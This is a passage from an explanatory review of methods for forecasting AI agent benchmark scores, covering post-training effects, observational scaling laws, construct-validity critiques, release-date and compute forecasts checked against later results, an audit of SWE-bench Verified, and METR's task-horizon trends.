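| C | 24.5% | 38.8% | 27.9% | 28.9% |

With AgentFounder as the base, changing only the post-training data moved the BrowseComp score by 8.5 points. The gain from the better base model also depended on the data. On BrowseComp it was 4.5 points with dataset A and 14.3 with dataset C, while on HLE it was 6.9 points with A and only 1.0 with C. The smaller differences could be due to chance. One laboratory prepared all three datasets, so methods probably vary more between companies than they did here.

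Results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified give some idea of the wider range:

| Version of the model | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, without example steps | 20.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Base model with ASAP, in SWE-agent | 34.2% | Qin and colleagues |
| Base model after training on 70,000 examples | 37.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| Qwen's post-trained release, in SWE-agent | 49.4% | Qin and colleagues |
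| Base model after NVIDIA's training on 16.8 billion tokens | 61.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen's post-trained release, score used for the ten pairs | 69.2% | Yu and colleagues |

Post-training doesn't account for all of this spread. The two scores for Qwen's own release are 20 points apart, and that difference must come mainly from the harness and other evaluation settings. But the two outside training efforts, which started from the same base model, ended 24 points apart, though differences in evaluation may explain part of that gap too.

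Base models with similar scores can also score very differently after post-training. With ASAP, the base models of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 scored 34.2% and 37.7%. Their developers' post-trained versions scored 49.4% and 74.0% in SWE-agent, so the gap grew from 3.5 points to almost 25. MiMo's base model finished 35% of its runs without changing any code, and post-training cut that to under 2%. Both models also became about twice as likely to revise their code after a failed test.

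To predict an agent's score from a measurement of its base model, a forecaster needs to know how much post-training the model will get and on what data, as well as the harness and limits of the final evaluation. Post-training and the harness are linked when a developer trains the model inside its own harness. It also helps to know whether the pretraining data included agent trajectories, because a base model that has seen many of them may have less to gain from post-training. A developer comparing its own checkpoints can hold most of these factors constant, so base-model measurements are likely to be useful for screening them. An outsider forecasting another company's next agent usually has neither the base model nor the details of its post-training.

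## Predicting agent scores from other benchmark scores

A released model's scores on standard tests are usually public. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed using these scores to predict performance on harder benchmarks, including agent benchmarks. They call the fits observational scaling laws because the method uses existing models instead of training a new series.

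### How the fit works

The forecaster begins with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The main table in Ruan and colleagues' study covers 77 open base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. A family is a set of models of different sizes from one developer, such as Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B.

Principal component analysis then condenses the columns. A principal component is a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores B, each measured from that benchmark's average B̄:

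S = w₁(B₁ − B̄₁) + w₂(B₂ − B̄₂) + …

The first component's weights spread the models out as widely as possible. The second component's weights do the same for the differences that remain, and so on. In this table, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Every benchmark contributes to the first component, so Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. They interpret the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

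Within a family, the components rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, since some developers get more capability from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues found that this line explained over 90% of the variance in the first component within each family they could compare.

The last step is a logistic curve from the components to the score Y on the target benchmark:

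Y ≈ (1 − h) + h·σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α),  where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The forecaster fits the β's, α and h on models that already have scores on the target benchmark. The value of h sets the floor of the curve, and in most fits it was 1, which means a floor of zero.

In an invented example, two ordinary benchmarks have average scores of 50% and 40%. Their first principal component has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and explains about 94% of the variance.

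| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | First component | Agent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39% | 17% | −25 | 5% |
| B | 40% | 35% | −10 | 11% |
| C | 52% | 51% | 10 | 29% |
| D | 69% | 57% | 25 | 50% |

The curve σ(0.06S − 1.5) fits all four agent scores to within a point. Suppose a new model, E, scores 74% and 72% on the ordinary benchmarks. Its component is S = 0.6 × 24 + 0.8 × 32 = 40, so the curve predicts an agent success rate of 71%. A straight line fitted to the same four models comes within 4 points of all their scores, but it predicts 60% for E. The choice of curve matters a lot when forecasting outside the range of the fitted models.

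The compute step is needed for a model that nobody has trained, but not for model E, which already has benchmark scores. If A and C belong to one family and C used ten times as much compute as A, the component rises by 35 for each tenfold increase. A third member with ten times C's compute would then have a component of 45 and a predicted agent success rate of 77%.

### The agent experiment

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agent tasks. They used the published agent scores of 27 post-trained models across the two benchmarks, nearly all released in 2023. The models ranged from Dolly, which solved none of the HumanEval problems, to GPT-4. As predictors, they used three components condensed from the models' scores on seven ordinary benchmarks.

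Ruan and colleagues held out the best 10% of models on each benchmark and fitted the curve to the rest. This excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. They report accurate predictions for all the held-out models, although these scored over 10 points higher than the models used to fit the curve. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

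The fitted formulas can also be written in terms of benchmark scores. The forecast is then the logistic function of a constant plus the weighted sum of the scores, with each score expressed as a fraction of 1.

| Ordinary benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.82 | −0.31 |
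| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 0.32 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | −0.42 | 2.28 |
| Constant | −6.37 | −5.06 |

The AgentBench formula gives GPT-4 a score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, assuming a GSM8K score of about 90%. Ten more points on HumanEval would add about 0.06.

HumanEval has the largest weight for both agent benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is important for agents. The other weights are hard to interpret. MMLU has a large weight for AgentBench and none for AgentBoard, while the reverse is true of GSM8K. The two agent benchmarks may require different skills, but when predictors are strongly correlated, a fit to so few models can also shift weight from one predictor to another without changing its predictions much.

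Three held-out scores, two from GPT-4 and one from Claude 2, are very little evidence. Claude 2 had no published score on HellaSwag or Winogrande, so its forecast relied on estimates for two of the seven predictors. Ruan and colleagues tested the same method much more extensively on short tasks such as unscrambling words and three-digit subtraction. They fitted the curve to models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B (a quarter of that for arithmetic) and predicted the scores of the stronger ones. Predictions based on the components had much smaller errors than those based on training compute. They couldn't make this comparison for agents because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' training compute.

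Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 as predictions about future models. Four months later, they tested the formulas on 20 newer base models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate, but the tests covered question-and-answer tasks rather than agent benchmarks.

The agent formulas can't be used for current models. Even for a model with a perfect score on all seven ordinary benchmarks, they forecast at most 0.62 on AgentBench and 59% on AgentBoard. Once models approach 100% on HumanEval and MMLU, those scores can't rise much further, even if the models become better agents. Base models' HumanEval scores also didn't predict the ranking of the later agents in Yu and colleagues' study, so a forecaster today would probably need harder benchmarks as predictors as well as newly fitted formulas.

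Refitting costs money because it requires running many models on the agent benchmark. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47, while randomly chosen models gave much worse ones. They tested this on maths problems with different prompting methods, and agent scores are probably noisier than these maths scores.

The experiment also doesn't show what happens when the harness changes. Ruan and colleagues list "simple agent scaffolding" among the limits of their study, and their formula has no term for the harness. The harness's effect ends up in the fitted constants, so the forecast applies to the harness used to produce the scores in the fit.

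### Why benchmark scores move together

The method depends on models that do well on one benchmark also doing well on others. Epoch AI computed rank correlations between 17 benchmarks in its public database (its notes on the analysis say 15) and found a median of 0.73. The median for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, differed by only about 0.1 from the median for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI cites these correlations as a reason to combine benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

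Each pair of benchmarks had to share at least five models. A correlation based on only five models has a standard error of about 0.5, so the result for any one pair may be very imprecise. The median over all pairs is more reliable.

A more serious objection is that models released years apart differ on almost any task. GPT-2 will rank below a 2025 model on coding, chess puzzles and French grammar, so scores on these tasks will correlate highly even if the tasks have nothing else in common. Epoch AI raises this problem itself. Its task-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while its Fiction.liveBench data cover only models released since December 2024.

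Release dates alone can make scores on two benchmarks correlate. Suppose that scores on both rise by 10 points a year, and that each model's scores vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently on each benchmark. Among models released on the same day, the two scores are uncorrelated. For models released evenly over T years, release dates contribute a variance of 10²T²/12 to each benchmark, and individual differences contribute 5² = 25. The correlation across all the models is the release-date variance divided by the total variance.

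| Range of release dates | Correlation between the benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 0.25 |
| 3 years | 0.75 |
| 6 years | 0.92 |

Three years of general progress could therefore produce a median of 0.73, even if models that are unusually good at one task were no more likely than others to be unusually good at another. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to remove the effect of general progress and see what is left.

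*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) measures how strongly benchmark scores correlate after accounting for model size. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The average rank correlation between the sets was 0.64. He then predicted each model's scores from its number of parameters and correlated only the differences between actual and predicted scores, which lowered the average to 0.48.

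So model size explains part of the agreement between these tasks, but a moderate correlation remains after correcting for it. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of general progress. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B are almost the same size, but Meta trained Llama-2 on 2 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. In Ruan and colleagues' table, Llama-3 8B scores 66% on MMLU and 38% on HumanEval, compared with 44% and 13% for Llama-2 7B. Correcting for size leaves both gains unexplained, so they add to the remaining correlation. Correcting for training data and release date too would probably reduce the 0.48 further.

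This matters less to someone predicting how the next generation of models will do on an agent benchmark, who can use general progress whatever its cause. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs the correlation that remains among similar models. The agent experiment gives little guidance on that choice. Its models came out within about a year of each other, but their MMLU scores ran from 26% to 86%, and a wide range of quality inflates correlations just as a wide range of release dates does.

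### What the components measure

Kearns is mainly concerned with construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. He argues that Ruan and colleagues' first component is largely a stand-in for model size. When he applied their method to BIG-Bench Hard, the first component explained at least 73% of the variance in every run. In the run he describes in detail, model size accounted for about half of the variation between models on that component (R² = 0.53).

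He also objects to how principal component analysis handles error. Psychologists who estimate abilities from test scores usually use a latent factor model:

B = LF + E

B is the table of scores, F holds each model's abilities, L describes how much each benchmark depends on each ability, and E is error specific to each benchmark. Using principal component analysis to estimate abilities amounts to setting E to zero. If a benchmark has an odd answer format that some models handle badly, their lower scores are then treated as a difference in capability, and this mistake carries over into forecasts for other benchmarks.

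Kearns's alternative keeps the error term and makes the abilities depend on model size. To compare its forecasts with those of an observational scaling law, he left out one set of questions at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted a line to the weakest 80% of scores on the missing set and predicted the top 20%. These are the average squared errors, on a transformed scale where smaller is better:

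| Predictor | Error on the weakest 80% (used in the fit) | Error on the top 20% (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Observational scaling law | 0.91 | 1.47 |
| Model size alone | 1.70 | 3.56 |

Kearns's model had the lower prediction error on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.64). One set, with questions about when a person could have visited a place, accounts for about 70% of that difference.

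The comparison with model size is more useful to a forecaster. The observational scaling law's error was less than half that of predictions from model size, which suggests that the first component is more than a stand-in for size. Kearns's results therefore support using several benchmark scores to predict another, even if he is right that nobody should call the first component "general capability". However, his results cover only multiple-choice questions, not agent tasks.

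Another of his conclusions looks weaker. In a standard latent factor model, a single factor explained 72% of the variance that the tests share. In his own model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%, and he concludes that including model size showed that the single factor was an illusion. But his model also replaces a straight-line relationship between ability and score with a logistic one. A version with the logistic relationship but without model size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the logistic curve, rather than model size, seems to have broken up the single factor.

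### Whether the fits last

A fitted curve is useful for forecasting only if later models stay on it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* for a related kind of curve, which uses pretraining compute to predict the best score developers can expect to reach after post-training. Their data cover about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,400 new ones on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and instruction-following, none of which is an agent benchmark.

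For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall on or below:

q(z) = y₀ + L·σ(a + bz)

Here z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, and L is the distance from floor to ceiling. They fitted the boundary to the models in one period and counted how many in the next period fell below it. The last three of the four periods were each three months long.

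On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error matters, because at 96%, twice as many models as intended would score above the boundary. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 points for a flat boundary that ignores compute. The longer check by Zhang and colleagues is more convincing. They evaluated models released up to March 2026, a year after the last period in the fit, and on most benchmarks none scored above the old boundary.

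The main exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, where newer models kept scoring above the boundary. In a separate fit by size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% on these problems at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they rose from 15% to 52%. Both increases presumably come partly from training small models on much more text, which also raises their training compute.

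Agent benchmarks seem more likely to behave like the maths problems than like MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues found that base models score close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro, so better post-training can raise the boundary only slightly. On the maths problems, base models score far below the boundary. Yu and colleagues' base models had a similar gap on SWE-bench Verified. If post-training for agents keeps improving, a boundary fitted to this year's agents will be too low for next year's.

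These results relate compute to scores, but the link between two benchmarks could be steadier, because better post-training may raise both scores. Zhang and colleagues provide one piece of evidence on this from a check for contamination, where models see test questions during training. They used 90 models to predict scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on an older set of maths problems. Models released after the competition could have trained on its questions, which would push their AIME scores above the prediction. Their scores were slightly higher than predicted, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The two tests are very similar, so predicting one from the other is much easier than predicting an agent's score from an exam.

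Zhang and colleagues also repeated the component analysis on their own data. Three components explained about 95% of the variance, close to Ruan and colleagues' figure, but only the first clearly rose with compute. Ruan and colleagues had found that the second and third generally rose too, though less regularly. The disagreement matters for forecasts of models that don't exist yet, because the AgentBoard formula gives the second component a weight of 2.60, compared with 3.02 for the first. If compute doesn't predict the second component, a forecaster has to guess its value, even if the curve is accurate.

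## Forecasting agent benchmarks from release date and compute

Future models have no benchmark scores, so forecasts of their performance as agents have to start from something known in advance, such as release date or planned training compute. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compares six ways of predicting a benchmark score from one of these inputs. The paper came out in February 2025 with forecasts for January 2026, which can now be checked against results.

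### The six methods

Two of the methods take one step. They fit a logistic curve directly from the input x, which is either the release date or the logarithm of training compute, to the benchmark score y:

y = σ(ax + b)

The other four take two steps. A straight line predicts a capability score z from the input, and a logistic curve then converts z into the benchmark score:

z = cx + d,  y = σ(ez + f)

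One option for z is the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, as in Ruan and colleagues' work. The other is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick which of two models' answers they prefer. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these comparisons.

Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the performance of the best models available at a given time, so they fitted the first step only to models that scored at least as high as every earlier release (or every model with less compute). They fitted the second step to all models, assuming that strong and weak models follow the same curve.

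Pimpale and colleagues also replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would give the same loss under a published scaling formula. They did this because developers often train small models on more text than is efficient, since small models are cheaper to run.

As with pretraining loss, small errors in the first step can grow when the logistic curve converts z into a score.

### The backtest

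Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 open models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean squared, in percentage points) for the best models in each test group:

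| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Two steps, through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used release date and the principal component, but Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo for their agent forecasts. Developers no longer publish training compute for most leading models, and some leading models lack the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component, but nearly all have an Elo rating. Elo also has no maximum, whereas the component stops rising once models reach the maximum score on every benchmark in it. However, an Elo rating is only meaningful relative to the other models in the pool, and the pool changes over time.

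Release date did well partly because the test covered only the best models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models in each group from a single known measure, the error was 14.6 points for release date, compared with 10.2 for compute, 8.0 for Elo and 6.8 for the component. Companies release small models alongside large ones, so a newer model is often weaker. Llama 3.2 1B came out about five months after Llama 3 70B but scored 17% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 52% for the older model.

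The backtest is fairly weak support for forecasts about agents. None of the six benchmarks is an agent benchmark, few models in each group counted as the best of their time, and some test periods lasted only two months. Some scores also look wrong. For example, Qwen2-72B scored 38% on MATH Level 5, but its successor, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1%, probably because of a problem with answer format.

### The forecasts for agents

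Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple harness so that they could compare the models' agent scores. They used SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level security puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions. The harness had a command-line shell, a Python shell and a file editor, and it stopped each run after 50 messages. They also used scores for eight models on RE-Bench, which came from METR, an organisation that evaluates how well AI systems work autonomously. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research engineering, and a score of 1.0 is the level of human experts.

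The same model could score much higher in a better harness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the public harness where it did best. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The "low-elicitation" forecast used only results from their own harness, and the "high-elicitation" forecast also used the best results from public leaderboards.

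| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 90% (1.0 on RE-Bench), with 95% interval where stated |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple harness | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench, simple harness | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
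| RE-Bench | 0.73 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The paper's list of contributions gives slightly different figures for SWE-bench Verified, 55% and 85%.

These forecasts were based on little data. Three of the 17 models had no Elo rating, which left 14 for the curve, and none of them solved more than 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness. Elo also seems to be an imprecise measure of agent skill. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ratings of 1285 and 1284, but GPT-4o solved 20.6% of the tasks and Claude 33.1%.

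### How the forecasts turned out

Mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command-line shell, is the closest match to the simple harness. The evaluation company Vals AI used it for its archived SWE-bench leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 76.4% and GPT-5.2 scores 75.8%. All three models came out before the end of 2025, but the leaderboard does not date individual runs, so these scores may not predate January. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, and that figure certainly predates January. By either source, the forecast of 54% was at least 20 points too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in the first half of 2025, scores 54.4% on the Vals AI leaderboard.

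The harness could explain part of this miss. By default, mini-SWE-agent allows 250 steps, so some runs could continue well past the point where Pimpale and colleagues' harness would have stopped them.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best agents' final 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified as 80.9%, so the 87% forecast was 6 points too high. That error is fairly small, but OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, had already raised the best score to 71.7%. A forecast of no change after o3 would have been 9 points too low.

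| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple harness | 54% | 74–76% | 20–22 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best agents | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, best agents | 66% | 89% on 35 of the 40 tasks | at least 12 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The Cybench result is for Claude Opus 4.5 and comes from the web page *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's published scores. Anthropic left out five tasks because of infrastructure constraints. Even if the agent had failed all five, it would have solved about 78% of the full set. The model came out in November 2025, but the test may have taken place after January. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 remaining tasks on every attempt. It would need to solve only one of the five omitted tasks to reach 90% of the full benchmark,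 so agents probably passed that mark before the forecast's 95% interval began in April.

The simple-harness forecast for Cybench is harder to grade. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, matching the forecast, but does not list the harness used. Stronger models also came out before January.

On RE-Bench, agents passed the expert level about a year before the central forecast, but probably within its interval, which was nearly eight years wide. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the forecast, because METR had put little effort into improving the harness behind its scores, while the score of 1.13 may come from a more carefully built agent.

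Human forecasters did about as well on SWE-bench Verified and much better on RE-Bench. In a survey reported by Epoch AI, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 on RE-Bench. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Cybench scores also rose faster than the survey's combined forecast. Overestimates were common on SWE-bench Verified. For example, *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that the best score was then 74.5%.

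### The missing 33-point gap

Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best agents would outscore the simple harness by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gap was about 5 to 7 points. For Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the gap was 4.5 points (76.4% on Vals AI's leaderboard and 80.9% for the best score), though those runs may have used different reasoning settings.

One explanation is that models have taken over work that harnesses used to do. The best harnesses of 2024 often had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying after a failure. A model that does all this without those prompts gains less from such a harness. This would explain why the simple-harness forecast was too low and the best-agent forecast too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method did not account for models that reason at length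 before acting.

The other explanation is that both scores were close to the maximum possible score, which depends on how many of the benchmark's tasks an agent can legitimately pass.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%).

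The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a working solution with a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. For example, one description covers only one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

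If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues forecast. On the other 418 tasks, the better harness would then have removed about 58% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures and about 62% of Claude Opus 4.5's, compared with 44% and 19% on all 500. So the harness may matter much less than it did in 2024, or it may matter as much as before on a benchmark where agents have few solvable tasks left to pass.

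However, agents pass some of the flawed tasks. On Vals AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 later scored 97% in mini-SWE-agent, a score that requires passing at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. Some of these passes probably come from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention, and recalled which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce specific details of some descriptions or solutions.

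Those 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about the size of the error in the best-agent forecast. Flawed tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so we can't tell whether the best agents of January 2026 were really below the forecast. The simple-harness result is more robust, because subtracting 6 points for contamination from a score of 76% would still leave it 16 points above the forecast.

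A third-party SWE-bench ranking from April 2026 lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%, which roughly matches the forecast that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026. The match is poor evidence that the method predicted coding ability correctly, because a score that high also requires passing most of the flawed tasks.

### What compute and release date stand in for

Pimpale and colleagues counted only pretraining compute, which leaves out post-training and the compute a model uses while it works on a task. Both have become more important since OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in late 2024. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A formula in which scores always rise with training compute would rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is stronger on coding tasks. Compute is still useful for comparing models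 that a developer trains in the same way, but it is a poor way to compare generations when the training method changes.

Release date avoids this problem because it can be used without specifying what caused the improvement. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that it reflects both growth in training compute and better algorithms. It also reflects better post-training, and newer models have had more chances to see a public benchmark's solutions during training. The harness stayed the same in the simple-harness data, so that trend came from the models, while the trend in the best-agent data also included improvements in harnesses.

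A forecast from release date therefore assumes that all of these will keep producing the same combined rate of progress. That assumption failed in the simple harness, where scores rose much faster than the 2022–2024 trend implied. Release dates can also be assigned in more than one way. The dataset dates GPT-3.5 Turbo's January 2024 version to March 2022, and moving a single early model by almost two years can noticeably change the slope of a line fitted to so few points. Trends in task horizon also rely on release dates.

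## Forecasting task-horizon growth

The best-known forecast from release dates concerns the task horizon, the length of task that an agent completes half the time. METR has found that the horizon of the best agents doubles at fairly regular intervals. The estimated doubling time depends on which years and tasks go into the fit, and modest differences in it lead to very different forecasts.

### How METR measures a horizon

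*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between two formats, working out the rules from examples alone, takes about an hour. The longest take up to 30 hours.

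Professionals with about five years' experience on average spent a total of 2,529 hours attempting most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For 21 tasks, METR's researchers estimated the length instead.

Agents then attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues counted each run as a success or a failure and fitted a logistic curve for each agent:

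p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), which is 50%, so h is the task horizon.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
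|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 36% |
| 5 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is typical of the agents that Kwa and colleagues tested.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster.

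The people METR timed had no previous knowledge of the code. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour.

The last step is a straight line through the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

log h = a + b × (release date)

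The doubling time is log 2 / b. Kwa and colleagues estimated it at 207 days for models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because a suite with easy tasks raises every agent's horizon together. If all the human times were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change unless the error affected only the long tasks.

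### Three doubling times and a year's forecast

In January 2026, METR released a second version of its measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR kept the old estimates for models before 2023. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. For models since 2024, it was 89 days, with no published interval.

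If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T days. The table starts from 320 minutes (5.3 hours), METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. The last column shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, about a month of work.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
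| 207 days (2025 paper) | 3.4 times | 18 hours | September 2028 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 6.9 times | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17 times | 93 hours | February 2027 |

The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, which widens the middle forecast from 37 hours to a range of 20 to 84 hours.

Part of the faster growth comes from the choice of tasks. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, which implies growth of 4.6 times a year, compared with 6.9 on the new suite. Switching to the new suite lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

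Another reason for caution is that METR's formula assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) replaced that assumption with a flexible curve fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the agents barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

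This matters for the period since 2023 because the horizon was about 4 minutes at the start of that period. Models crossed the easy stretch during 2023 and 2024, which would make growth in those years look faster than the underlying improvement. But the easy stretch can't explain the later growth, which was entirely above it. The horizon rose from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, a doubling time of roughly 100 days.

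### How the trend did on later models

A forecaster using the 2025 paper had two trends to choose from. Besides the 207-day doubling time, Kwa and colleagues reported 143 days for models released in 2024, and they found that OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) was significantly above the long-run trend. Here are both trends extended from o3's published horizon of 110 minutes:

| Forecast or measurement | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
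|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day trend | 2.7 hours | 3.9 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 143-day trend | 3.2 hours | 5.4 hours | 7.7 hours |
| METR, original tasks | 2.3 hours | 4.8 hours | – |
| METR, new tasks | 3.6 hours | 5.3 hours | about 12 hours |

Both trends gave good forecasts for the first two models. The faster trend's forecast for Opus 4.5, made seven months ahead, was within 2% of METR's January estimate. Both forecasts for Opus 4.6 were too low, but METR's interval for that model was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), which includes the faster trend's forecast and narrowly excludes the slower one's. Lee notes that the apparent speed-up could be real or a statistical artefact.

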